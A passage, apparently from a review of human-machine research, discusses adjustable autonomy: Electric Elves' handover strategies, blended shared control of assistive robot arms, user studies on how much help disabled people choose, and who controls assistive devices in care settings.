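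Each member of the group had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to speak at research meetings. Its hardest regular decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but constant questions were a nuisance, and a late answer left colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

In the first version, Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices: which action to take, and whether to take it without asking. When the rules called for a question, Friday waited for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up and wasted their time because no answer came. The developers then added a limit, so that after five minutes without a reply Friday acted on its own. This helped, but round-the-clock use produced some serious errors:

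- Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from too few examples, and the time limit had run out.

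The time limit contributed directly to two of these errors. In both, the limit expired and the software made the decision without a good basis for it. A longer limit would have given the users more time to step in, but it wouldn't have prevented the 50 delays, because each one correctly followed a learned rule and the software didn't account for how the annoyance accumulated.

The new design used a *transfer-of-control strategy*, Scerri and colleagues' term for a planned sequence of handovers and postponements. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human for five minutes, then let the agent decide". D is a change that relieves the time pressure, such as moving the meeting back by 15 minutes, so HDHA means ask, postpone, ask again and then act. For a stove, the closest equivalent to D is probably turning the burner down. A monitor might ask for two minutes, lower the heat, ask for another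 ten minutes and then switch the stove off.

To compare sequences, the planner needs four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what the delay costs, and what a postponement costs and gains. If the decisions don't get better or worse with time, the value of asking until time *T* and then acting is

(chance of a reply by *T*) × (value of the person's decision − average cost of waiting for it) + (chance of no reply by *T*) × (value of the system's decision − cost of waiting until *T*).

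A time limit makes sense when the harm from waiting another minute will eventually exceed the expected benefit. Suppose the person's decision is worth 6 points more than the system's, and the chance of a reply each minute is about one in five. Waiting another minute then has an expected benefit of about 1.2 points. If the harm stays at 1 point a minute, the system should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. If the harm rises to 2 points a minute after ten minutes, the system should act then. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. With stock on the lowest heat, there may never be a good time to take the decision away from the resident, but with a pan of oil there clearly is, and it comes early.

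The planner worked out the best action for about 2,800 situations per meeting, using the time, the user's location, earlier delays and other details. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. In the model, the best plan depended on the circumstances. For a small meeting with an active participant who was in their office, the estimated value was 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, it was 14.6 for both acting alone and asking first. These values come from the developers' assumptions about penalties and reply times, not from measurements of how well the meetings went.

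Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the four errors after the change. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the developers were evaluating their own system, Tambe and Pynadath were among its users, and there was no comparison group. In *Electric Elves* (2008), a later account of what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues also drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms in offices.

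Some sequences don't need a planner. For choosing a speaker, the developers replaced the planning software with three lines of code that asked and then acted. The result was almost the same because the stakes and the pattern of replies varied little from one meeting to the next. The Gloucester smart house also uses a fixed sequence, in which it prompts and then intervenes. A fixed sequence is reasonable if the danger grows at about the same speed each time and the resident answers about as quickly. It is less suitable for a stove that she uses for both stock and frying, because the danger grows faster with frying.

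The planner also asked less often as the expected delay in replying grew, and when the delay was long enough it made every decision itself. This avoids pointless messages to office workers who are travelling, but in assistive use it could give a person whose speech or movement is slow fewer chances to decide. A designer could prevent this by making the system ask early enough to allow for the person's usual response time.

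Users of Electric Elves could also forbid the assistant to take certain actions, or require it to take them, in situations they described. Some ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime, and others specified situations in which it could only ask. The planner couldn't override these constraints, however good the alternative looked. When the developers combined ten constraints from all the users, they eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 situations from the plan. But no single user was able or willing to provide ten, so most of each assistant's behaviour still followed from the developers' estimates.

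### Blending two sets of commands

Bringing a spoon to a bowl takes continuous small corrections, and no one would want to approve each of them. For movements like this, shared control can combine the two sets of commands at every moment, with *α* as the arbitration weight:

output = *α* × robot command + (1 − *α*) × user command

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) used this formula in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* for a robot arm that people steered with a joystick. If the user steers the hand left at 10 cm per second while the robot commands 10 cm per second forward, then with *α* = 0.3 the hand moves left at 7 cm per second and forward at 3.

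If the two commands are directly opposed and equally fast, the hand moves in the direction of the command with the larger share. For example, if the user pushes left at 10 cm per second and the robot's command is 10 cm per second to the right, the hand moves left at 4 cm per second when *α* = 0.3 and right at 2 cm per second when *α* = 0.6.

The value of *α* usually varies with the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. In this system, the robot calculated a confidence for each object on the table from how well the user's command agreed with a movement towards that object and how near the hand already was. It then helped with the most likely object. Steering away from an object lowers the confidence for that object, and so usually lowers *α*. But if the hand is already close to the wrong bowl, its nearness still raises the confidence for that bowl, and the user may have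 to work harder to steer away.

An *arbitration function* converts confidence into *α*. The one that Gopinath and colleagues used has three settings. Below a starting confidence, *α* is 0. Above a saturation confidence, it stays at a maximum. In between, it rises in a straight line:

*α* = maximum × (confidence − start) ÷ (saturation − start)

If the start is 0.3, the saturation 0.7 and the maximum 0.6, a confidence of 0.5 is halfway between start and saturation, so *α* is half the maximum, or 0.3. Lowering the maximum to 0.4 reduces *α* to 0.2. Changing the start or saturation instead shifts the confidence level at which help begins or reaches its maximum.

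| Change | *α* at confidence 0.4 | at 0.5 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maximum lowered to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Start raised to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Saturation lowered to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A user who asks for "less help" may need a lower maximum level of assistance if the robot feels too strong near the target, or a higher threshold for starting to help if it joins in before the goal is clear.

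In the customisation experiment by Gopinath and colleagues, an operator translated such requests into settings, usually changing more than one at a time so that users would notice the difference. "More" raised the maximum and lowered both confidence settings. "Less" lowered the maximum and raised the saturation confidence, but according to the published table it also lowered the starting confidence. With the settings above and the usual first step of 0.1, "less" reduces *α* from 0.3 to 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5, but raises it from 0 to about 0.08 at a confidence of 0.3, so the robot joins in earlier than before. The lower starting confidence could be a misprint, since it is an odd change to make for someone who wants less help. If the table is correct, "less" has two different effects, as "ask me less" does.

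A physical control can have the same problem. In *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, Jain and Argall proposed letting disabled users adjust a robot arm with a knob, a slider or buttons while using it. They designed the controls after consulting an occupational therapist and a quadriplegic user. The paper is a research plan without results. Under the plan, the control could change the saturation confidence, the maximum, or *α* itself.

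The effect of turning the knob depends on which parameter it sets. With the earlier settings and a confidence of 0.5, a knob at 0.7 gives *α* = 0.3 if it sets the saturation confidence, 0.35 if it sets the maximum and 0.7 if it sets *α* directly. Turning it up to 0.9 reduces the help to 0.2 in the first case, because the robot then needs a higher confidence to give full assistance, but increases the help in the other two. In the first case, a designer would have to reverse the scale so that turning the knob up gives more help.

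Directly setting *α*, the robot's share of control, is the easiest method to explain, but it removes a safeguard. The robot has the same share whether it is guessing or nearly certain, so the user has to notice a wrong guess and lower *α*.

Blending also needs a rule for when the user stops giving commands. If the user lets go of the joystick, their command is zero, and the formula alone leaves *α* times the robot's command. At *α* = 0.3, the arm would continue at 30% of the robot's intended speed. Letting go may mean "carry on" for one user and "stop" for another, so somebody has to choose what the arm does, as with the unanswered stove monitor.

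### What a user can understand and predict

A system is easiest to predict when its setting specifies a permission for each action. The resident can say in one sentence what the monitor will do, including what happens if she doesn't answer, and a carer can check by leaving a burner on. Its mistakes are predictable too, so a pot of stock that triggers a shut-off today will trigger one next week.

With thresholds, a user can understand that the system asks when it is unsure, but can't see *p*. If the monitor asks on Monday and switches the stove off on Tuesday, the resident can't tell whether it was more certain on Tuesday or gave more weight to the interruption. LookOut also keeps learning from the user's email, so its behaviour can change without anyone changing a setting. In manual mode, however, LookOut can show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, and the user can point at the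 icon to read what it would have done. A stove monitor could run this way for a few weeks before anyone let it control the power. The resident and her daughter could then go through a list of real occasions and say where they disagreed, which is much easier than choosing a number between 0 and 1.

A fixed sequence with few steps is nearly as predictable as a single permission. A planned sequence is harder to predict, because nobody can remember what a planner would do in thousands of situations. Some users of Electric Elves started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. They understood the system well enough to work around it, but they were the ones who adjusted. The constraints they set were more dependable, so someone who had ruled out lunchtime meetings could be sure that the assistant wouldn't move a meeting to lunchtime.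 But a constraint can also affect what the assistant does at other times, because the planner has to avoid earlier steps that might lead to the forbidden situation.

Users of a blended system can learn what the arm does better by moving it than from a settings menu, but it is harder for them to tell why it moved. If the hand drifts to the right, the robot may have picked the wrong object or the user may have pushed the joystick slightly off course, and someone with a tremor will find these especially hard to tell apart. Keeping the maximum *α* below 0.5 guarantees that the arm will move in the user's direction if they push directly against the robot at the same speed. Users still can't see where the robot is trying to go, so a light on the object it has chosen might help more than a finer slider.

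## How much assistance do people with motor impairments choose?

Studies with people who have motor impairments suggest that speed and effort explain only part of how much assistance they want. A designer who sets the robot's default share of control to the level at which people finish a task fastest may therefore not give users the level they prefer. But the evidence that disabled people knowingly give up performance to keep control is weaker than it first appears, and in one study the uninjured participants did so most clearly.

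### Less effort without more satisfaction

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) tested a robot arm called the UCF-MANUS with ten people who had spinal cord injuries at neck level. Participants were 41 years old on average, and most could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. Once a week for three weeks, they used the arm to fetch six household items, such as a cereal box and a remote control, from shelves at countertop height and near the floor.

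In *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients* (Kim, 2009), the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two modes for controlling a robot arm. The manual group had 18 buttons for moving and turning the gripper. The autonomous group used a few buttons to centre the camera on an object and then clicked once, and the arm reached for the object and grasped it by itself.

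At the end, participants completed a questionnaire on how an assistive device affects their lives. Scores run from −3 (the most negative effect) to +3 (the most positive). The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Score | Autonomous group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 (0.60) | 2.18 (0.45) |
| Adaptability | 2.13 (0.81) | 2.70 (0.22) |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 (0.77) | 1.70 (0.29) |
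| Overall | 2.00 (0.67) | 2.19 (0.22) |

Kim and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but they report a significant correlation of about −0.9 within the autonomous group. In an ordinary two-sided test, a correlation that size needs at least five people to be significant, so an even split is a reasonable guess. With five in each group, chance could easily produce an overall difference of 0.19 points, and the paper includes no significance test for it. The manual group also scored lower on self-esteem. It is safer to conclude that the autonomous mode failed to raise satisfaction than that it lowered it.

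Accounts differ on how much better the autonomous mode performed. The 2010 paper describes it as both faster and easier. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two modes took comparable times by the end of the study, though the autonomous mode still needed significantly less effort. The *Clinical Activities* page of UCF's Assistive Robotics Lab helps explain the difference. The manual group got faster with practice, while the autonomous group's times stayed steady because the robot's own movements largely determined them. On the high shelf, the two groups' times did not differ detectably. On the low shelf, where the gripper often blocked the user's view of the object, the autonomous group was faster. The autonomous group needed far fewer clicks on both shelves.

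Rupp and Behal (2022) wrote in *Cyber Human Interaction* that users in the same trial, which Behal had led, preferred manual control. The trial's design can't show that, because each person had only one mode and nobody chose between them. In the exit interviews, which are more relevant to the question, users felt that they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also expressed satisfaction with being in charge in manual mode.

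### Where people stop when they can adjust the help

A more direct test is to let people adjust the amount of help and see what level they choose. Gopinath and colleagues did this with the blended joystick control whose arbitration function is explained in the previous section. Their 17 participants were 13 uninjured people, with an average age of 26, and four men with spinal cord injuries, with an average age of 35. In one task, participants steered the arm into position to grasp a mug or a box, and in the other they steered a spoon to one of two bowls.

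Before each task, participants tried the arm with no help and at minimum, medium and maximum assistance. They then asked aloud for more or less help, and an operator adjusted the parameters to match. Participants continued until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. The second task started from the setting each person had chosen in the first. With two tasks each, the 17 participants completed 34 rounds of customisation.

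In 7 of the 34 rounds, people were slower at their chosen setting than at maximum assistance, by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds, they switched modes more often. A joystick with two or three axes can't command all six directions of movement and rotation at once, so the user has to keep switching which ones it controls, and the number of switches is a rough measure of effort. Since everyone had already tried the maximum, Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not simply minimising time or effort.

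These two counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Each person did only three trials at each setting. Even if the chosen setting and the maximum were equally fast, chance alone would put roughly five to nine of the 34 rounds beyond a margin of one standard error, and the observed seven is in the middle of that range. If the two settings needed the same effort, the chosen setting would still be expected to have more switches in up to half the rounds, or 17, which is more than the 14 observed. The paper also doesn't split the counts by injury. Injured participants account for only 8 of the 34 rounds, so all of the slower rounds could have come from uninjured people.

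The change between the two tasks is more informative. In the second phase, the injured participants on average increased the assistance (p = 0.020), and their times and mode switches improved from the first task to the second. The uninjured participants on average reduced the assistance (p = 0.006) even though, as Gopinath and colleagues remark, their performance got worse. So the clearest case of people giving up performance for control comes from participants who don't need such an arm, while the four injured participants, who might depend on one, were moving towards the better-performing setting.

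This result is the opposite of what Rupp and Behal propose. In their view, uninjured people may be happy to leave the work to a robot, whereas disabled people see the robot as a way to regain control over their surroundings, and an autonomous one as "one more external agent" that does things for them. A sample of four injured men is too small to refute this view. The groups also differed in age and sex, and the uninjured participants may have reduced the help because they had learned to drive the arm well. Still, the disagreement shows that it is risky to use uninjured participants as a guide. A default based on this study's average would mostly reflect the choices of 13 uninjured young adults, and would probably give the injured users less help than they went on to ask for.

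The injured participants were significantly slower than the uninjured ones with no help and at the minimum and maximum settings, but not at the settings they chose themselves (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the two groups' performance at the chosen settings "statistically equivalent". That claim is too strong, because a test with only four people in one group can easily miss a real difference.

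How the operator translated requests into settings also affected every result, since asking for "less" may have made the robot join in earlier, as the previous section showed. People who could change the settings directly might have chosen different ones.

### How much the alternative costs

Even full manual control was feasible in Gopinath and colleagues' study, but it often isn't for eating. One participant in the feeding study *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had access to a robot arm with no autonomous features. He estimated that picking up one piece of fruit with the arm and bringing it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. A trial with the researchers' feeding robot took a minute and a half on average.

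All ten participants who came to the laboratory had mobility impairments, mostly from high spinal cord injuries. A robot speared pieces of apple, strawberry and melon and brought them to their mouths. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the food, the angle of the fork, when to approach and the angle at which the food reached the mouth, and the robot carried out each choice. In each of three partly autonomous versions, the robot made one of these decisions itself: how to pick up the food, when to approach, or how to offer it. Participants also saw the robot make a planned error and recover from it in each of these three versions.

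Participants' ratings of the four versions did not differ significantly. They tended slightly to favour the low-autonomy version for daily use, although they agreed that it took more effort than the fully autonomous robot they had used earlier in the visit. Automating one of the three decisions did little to reduce that effort, which may be why few people preferred it. Eight more people with mobility impairments watched videos of an actor using the same versions. Their average intention to use the robot was 4.00 out of 5 for low autonomy and between 3.57 and 4.14 for the three partly autonomous versions without errors, and these differences were not significant either.

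The answer to the title question is therefore narrower than "no", because the comparison left out both ends of the scale. The low-autonomy robot still planned and made every movement itself, and the fully autonomous one was used only in the earlier session. Participants did clearly prefer to give commands by voice when eating alone and through a screen when eating in company. The sample of ten was large enough to detect that preference, so any preference about autonomy was probably weaker or varied more from person to person.

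The comments suggest that the amount of assistance people wanted varied. A man with a C1 injury, the highest level in the neck, disliked going through the meal step by step. He wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything except the speed, which he wanted to control himself. A participant with arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) thought the autonomous mode was better for most things, but suggested that the robot should ask him how to proceed if it failed to pick something up. His setting would change with the outcome, and neither man's preference corresponds to a single position on a scale.

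Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared the six participants with more severe limitations with the four whose limitations were less severe. The first group gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, found the robot significantly more useful, and had a more favourable attitude towards it. The researchers infer that people with less severe limitations expect more of a robot, which is plausible, since they have better alternatives. The first group's ratings were higher across the versions, and the effect of the autonomy level did not differ significantly between the groups, so the result doesn't mean that people with more severe impairments want more autonomy.

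A better interface can also make it easier to keep control. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes a study in which 15 people with profound motor deficits, all new to the robot, used a web page to operate a two-armed robot in Atlanta from their own locations across the United States. They agreed that the system was easy to use and would meaningfully improve their lives, even though the robot had only low-level autonomy. When a person rejects manual control on a bad interface, the interface may be the reason.

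### Asking people to name a level

Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) studied this question directly in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*. They recruited 24 wheelchair users, 12 men and 12 women aged 19 to 68, at a rehabilitation and care trade fair in Düsseldorf. All but one had limited or no arm and hand function. Each used a robot arm to move boxes from a shelf into a basket. The system suggested a direction of movement with an arrow on smart glasses, and the user followed it or asked for another suggestion with a head movement, a joystick or a button.

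All participants completed the task. Afterwards, they rated how much automation they would like on a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous. Most answers were at or below the middle of the scale. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. The scale starts at 1 in the paper's description of the method but at 0 in its results, so 5 may not be the exact midpoint. Participants explained that they wanted to remain independent of technical devices, but they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential, given their physical limitations.

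This is the largest of the four samples, and everyone in it is an intended user. But participants had tried only one kind of control, from the middle of the scale, so they rated full autonomy and full manual control without having used either on this system. Of the 24, 14 had never used an assistive arm before. Some may also have chosen the middle because they were unsure what the numbers meant. The answers are good evidence that wheelchair users at such a fair don't like the idea of a fully autonomous arm, but weaker evidence of what they would choose on an arm at home.

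Newer research with disabled participants has looked at other settings. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis gave feedback on how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. They saw the robot on video, and a hidden operator controlled its arm so that it performed consistently. Their opinions therefore didn't depend on whether the robot happened to drop something, which was one of the difficulties in the earlier studies. However, the study doesn't show how much people would let a robot decide if it sometimes made such mistakes.

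### Why someone might take less help than is available

One possible reason is the sense of agency, but it doesn't simply fall as the machine does more. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), participants made fewer errors as the level of automation rose, and they reported a stronger sense of agency at the two intermediate levels than under full manual control. At the highest level, they were about as satisfied with the outcome as at the level below but felt less absorbed in the task, probably because the machine restricted what they could do. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) similarly links agency mainly to doing the task successfully. If this holds for assistive arms, a person who can barely control an arm alone may feel more in control with some help, and a moderate setting could give the strongest sense of agency.

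Whether this holds for people with motor impairments needs to be tested with them. Yang and colleagues call for such work and note that perceived control significantly affects whether physically disabled people intend to use care robots. It would help to measure both how much assistance people choose and their sense of agency, as in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), where participants set the robot's share of control with a dial.

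Errors are a simpler explanation, and the UCF-MANUS data fit it fairly well. In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.9), and those who took longer also tended to be less satisfied (−0.7, not significant). In the manual group, the correlations were only −0.3 and −0.1. Kim and colleagues conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. The two groups' fitted satisfaction scores were about the same where the autonomous system worked at its best. If this explanation is right, users don't object to autonomy itself, and a more reliable robot would close the gap. But each group had only around five people, so one very dissatisfied person could produce a correlation as strong as −0.9.

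*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) also summarises earlier research as showing that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants were more tolerant than this suggests. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. None of them noticed the deliberate timing error, a five-second delay. But the robot always recovered after one retry, and a dropped strawberry does little harm. People would presumably accept far fewer errors from a robot holding hot soup.

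Users can also come to distrust a system that has made no error. Goldau and colleagues' participants were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed the arrow, and some stopped trusting the suggestions. They wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. A user like this might ask for less automation when they actually need more information.

The enjoyment of skill is harder to separate from control and reliability, because none of these studies measured pride in a skill on its own. The manual group in the UCF-MANUS trial improved a great deal over three weeks, and people may value a skill they have worked at. Rupp and Behal favour a similar explanation, that manual control gives users a way to regain competence. But self-esteem, the score most likely to reflect pride in a skill, was slightly lower in the manual group.

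People's choices also depend on whom or what they want to be independent of. Goldau and colleagues' participants spoke of independence from technical devices. In the feeding study, a participant with a C2 injury described "a remarkable amount of independence" after a robot had fed him fully autonomously, because he could eat by himself. Another liked the thought of eating quietly with nobody around. Their alternative was a carer holding the fork, so the robot's autonomy added to their own. Someone who compares the robot with moving an arm themselves, however slowly, may feel that the same autonomy takes away from theirs. These people will give different answers when asked what level of automation they prefer, even if they value independence equally.

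Participants used the systems only briefly, which affects all of these explanations. Those at the trade fair spent about an hour with the system, and most found it strenuous at first. People who were used to driving a robot arm with an ordinary joystick found it especially hard to adapt. Estimates of how long it would take to become proficient at home ranged from a few hours to several weeks. Participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study settled on a level of assistance within 15 minutes.

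Practice could shift the preferred level in either direction. Someone who learns to drive the arm well may want less help, as the uninjured participants in that study perhaps did. But someone who has often seen the robot succeed may be happy to let it work on its own, and a person who tires by evening may want that every evening. The UCF-MANUS trial shows that the timing of a comparison can matter a lot, even within three weeks. The autonomous group was much faster in the first week, but the manual group had largely caught up by the third.

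## Who controls the setting in homes and care, and what do they want from it?

In Gopinath and colleagues' study, the person steering the robot arm decided how much help to get, and an operator entered the numbers. In homes and care, the person who receives the help often can't change the setting, and the person who can may live elsewhere. The two often want different things from the setting, and they disagree most about safety.

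### Who can reach the control

Control often depends on who has the right tool or password. A clinician or dealer usually programs a powered wheelchair's speed limits with equipment that the user doesn't own, so someone who finds the chair too slow has to make an appointment. If a stove monitor has an app, whoever holds the account password can change its settings remotely, while the resident may have only a button that cancels one shut-off without changing the rule. Care staff may control a shared robot through its task list.

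This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a son installs a stove monitor in his mother's home and creates the account on his phone. He then receives the alerts and controls the settings until he shares access, and his mother might not know the settings exist.

A study of family carers shows how a design can build in the same arrangement. For *Co-Designing Ambient Assisted Living (AAL) Environments*, Hwang, Truong and colleagues (2015) worked with six women, aged 37 to 77, who were caring for a husband or parent with dementia. The carers watched an animated video of COACH, a system that guides people through handwashing with spoken, picture and video prompts. They then helped design a "caregiver interface" in two workshops, and two of them tried a paper version at home.

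In this design, the carer uses a set-up screen to enter which rooms have sensors, who else shares the care, how to contact them, and what kind of prompt suits the relative. The relative doesn't enter anything. People with dementia did not take part in the study either, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they learned about the needs of people with dementia only through the carers.

The researchers also apply a scale of automation to this setting, running from no assistance, through suggestions that need the carer's permission, to assistance without any input from the carer. At the middle step, "consent" means the carer's consent, so a setting called "ask first" has to specify whom the system asks. A stove monitor built this way could text a daughter for permission and switch the stove off when she agrees, without asking her mother, who is standing in the kitchen.

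### What family carers ask for

The six carers wanted detailed control over the system. They wanted to choose which activities to hand over, although they disagreed about which ones they would trust to a machine. They also wanted to decide what each prompt said and what triggered it, such as a wrong action, a spoken phrase or a long pause. They wanted the system to alert them immediately to dangers such as a stove left on, or if their relative stopped responding partway through an activity. They also wanted to be able to start, pause or cancel the help at short notice.

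Their reasons came from experience and drew on details a manufacturer could not know in advance. One wife said her husband would feel put down if anybody told him "great job". A daughter suggested using her own or her mother's recorded voice to help her father recognise his gardening tools.

But the carers found specifying all this onerous. If making tea has eight steps, and each needs a type of prompt, some wording and a trigger, the carer has to make 24 choices, and may have to revise them as the relative's abilities change. Carers also improvise much of what they do. At first the participants wanted to schedule help as far ahead as possible, but with the paper version in front of them, one asked, "How do you program the unpredictable?" Hwang and colleagues proposed that carers could share ready-made templates online and adapt them. They had not tested this, and somebody would still need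 to check that a template suited the person.

Carers in the workshops reported in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) wanted the assistant to take more initiative. The researchers held four sessions with six family carers and four with three older adults who received care from family or friends. One carer imagined an assistant that would work out that the household needed a ramp, a hospital bed and a wheelchair, then explain where to get them and who would pay. Such an assistant would take a lot of initiative in advising the carer, but it wouldn't need permission to act on the older person because it wouldn't be doing so.

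The carers also prioritized help with persuading older people to accept care. One suggested a video of a famous actor explaining that it is fine to wear adult diapers. Another carer, who also identified as an older adult, doubted that older people would find the subject so embarrassing. In their separate sessions, the older adults prioritized quick access to information and to contact with other people. They also described losing independence and control as one of the hard parts of needing care.

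The scale of initiative doesn't capture persuasion well. An assistant that repeats a suggestion five times in a trusted voice is still only suggesting, but it may leave the person less free than one that asks once and then acts. A household that limits a device to suggestions may also want to limit how often it repeats them and whose voice it uses.

Some carers wanted technology to help restore part of their relationship with the person they cared for. One noticed that mornings with her mother began with a list of needs. She wanted her mother to record these requests so they could say good morning before she checked the messages. A system that sends every decision to the carer's phone could make things worse for someone like her.

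### What the people receiving help ask for

Residents of a nursing home wanted a say over each service separately. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines plans for a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy sessions and accompany them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

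Some residents might want only the robot's reminder, while others might want its company as well. Two preferred to return from therapy alone, one because they didn't want to tell the robot where to go and the other because they didn't want to burden it. One resident was happy for the robot to knock, come in and explain itself, while another insisted that it ask permission first. A third did not want to deal with the robot every day. Staff can't infer much about one of these preferences from another, so a single "low", "medium" or "high" setting would not capture them.

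People with dementia raised similar objections in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (Löbe and Petersen, 2025). Löbe and Petersen interviewed 12 people with dementia, ten of them at an early stage, and 15 family carers in Germany. The interviewers used short comic strips to present three technologies: a GPS bracelet, a camera system that detects negative emotions and alerts the carer, and devices that help with getting dressed.

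Many people in both groups rejected constant location tracking. Many also rejected clothing instructions that the user could not alter, though some found it acceptable for a device to suggest only the order in which to put clothes on. These objections concern quite different levels of initiative, since the dressing device tells the person what to do and the tracking bracelet only reports the wearer's location.

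Reporting matters because it can expose people to blame. One man with dementia said that if someone has been told not to go to the lake and keeps going, the tracker will reveal it and "he will certainly be reproached afterwards". The same applies to the stove monitor's "record only" setting. It looks like the mildest of the five because the monitor never controls the stove, but if the resident's son can read the log, every forgotten burner could lead to an argument.

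The emotion detector drew the strongest criticism of this kind. It would alert a carer at an early sign of anger so that the carer could calm the person down. Some participants hoped this would prevent quarrels, but many in both groups argued that people with dementia have a right to be angry if they aren't endangering anyone. They objected to what the carer would do with the information, so lowering the detector's level of automation would not resolve their objection.

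Some people with dementia feared accidents and preferred to rely on other people, while others would accept more risk for freedom or privacy. Participants with dementia also tended to prefer a person's help to the dressing technology. One carer thought some people might prefer the technology, because advice from a clothes hanger might feel less patronising than advice from a relative.

Participants were judging drawings of devices that most of them had never used. Many of those with dementia did not want the devices yet, but could imagine wanting them later or for people with more severe symptoms. There is less evidence from actual use. In their review of social robots, Olatunji and colleagues describe tests in which older adults completed tasks with both a low and a high level of robot autonomy and generally preferred the level that kept them actively involved. Both levels involved them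 to some extent, so the tests don't show how they would have felt about a robot that left them out.

### Does it matter who else is in control?

In the household-robot survey by Yang and colleagues, third-party involvement lowered the expected sense of agency more than autonomous action did (by 1.996 points against 0.865). This suggests that designers can't protect someone's sense of control just by making the machine do less. A stove monitor that waits for permission from a stranger in a call centre may leave a resident feeling less in control than one that acts automatically on rules she chose. However, when two robots both acted by themselves, the expected sense of agency differed by only about one point between one the user had taught and one the manufacturer had programmed.

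Respondents who wrote that they trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher in the model. That raises the professionally operated robot's rating from 1.4 to 2.6 out of 5, about level with the robot that the user taught. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.0. It also covers only manufacturers and paid professionals, because relatives controlled none of the robots. A resident may trust her daughter far more than a company, but her daughter may also bring up personal matters with her that a company wouldn't.

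The survey supports only limited conclusions about care, since all 21 respondents were young adults imagining a robot they had seen in a 90-second video. The highest-rated version isn't an option for someone who can't steer a robot, and even some of these young adults rated it lower because they doubted they could control it well. The survey gives a good reason to ask older and disabled people about third parties, but its coefficients should not be used to predict their answers.

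In the second part of the survey, respondents ranked the four robots for household tasks and wanted more involvement as the risk rose. They mostly preferred an autonomous robot for watering plants or fetching the mail. For fetching their own medication after surgery and for preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

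They also most often chose to operate the robot themselves when they were out of town and it was to play a board game with their ill mother. From the mother's point of view, the respondent is the third party, but Yang and colleagues did not ask how much control she would feel she had. People may dislike having a third party run their own robot and still want to run their mother's, and two family members can easily both want control because the task matters.

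### Controlling a robot from somewhere else

Carers who operate a robot remotely have their own reasons for changing its level of autonomy. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2022) tested a wheeled video-calling robot with 20 people in the role of a carer, who operated it in a test apartment from another room. In the assisted mode, they steered with a mouse and the robot slowed near obstacles. In the autonomous mode, they chose a destination on a map and the robot found its own way, but they could take over by clicking the video image.

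The simple task was to find the resident, have a short conversation and return to the charger. The longer one was to inspect the home, including the front door, the kitchen tap and anything on the floor that might cause a fall.

| Result | Simple task, assisted | Simple task, autonomous | Inspection, assisted | Inspection, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed all parts, out of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
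| Average self-rated success, out of 5 | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Average frustration, out of 5 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more automation improved performance on the simple task and less automation improved it on the complex one. The ratings fit this conclusion, but the completion counts don't. The counts are also hard to compare between modes, because the researchers credited some runs to the assisted mode when a participant had started in the autonomous mode but done most of the work by hand. In each mode, fewer than half of the participants noticed the fall hazard during the inspection. That probably matters more to a daughter checking on her father's home than which mode she prefers.

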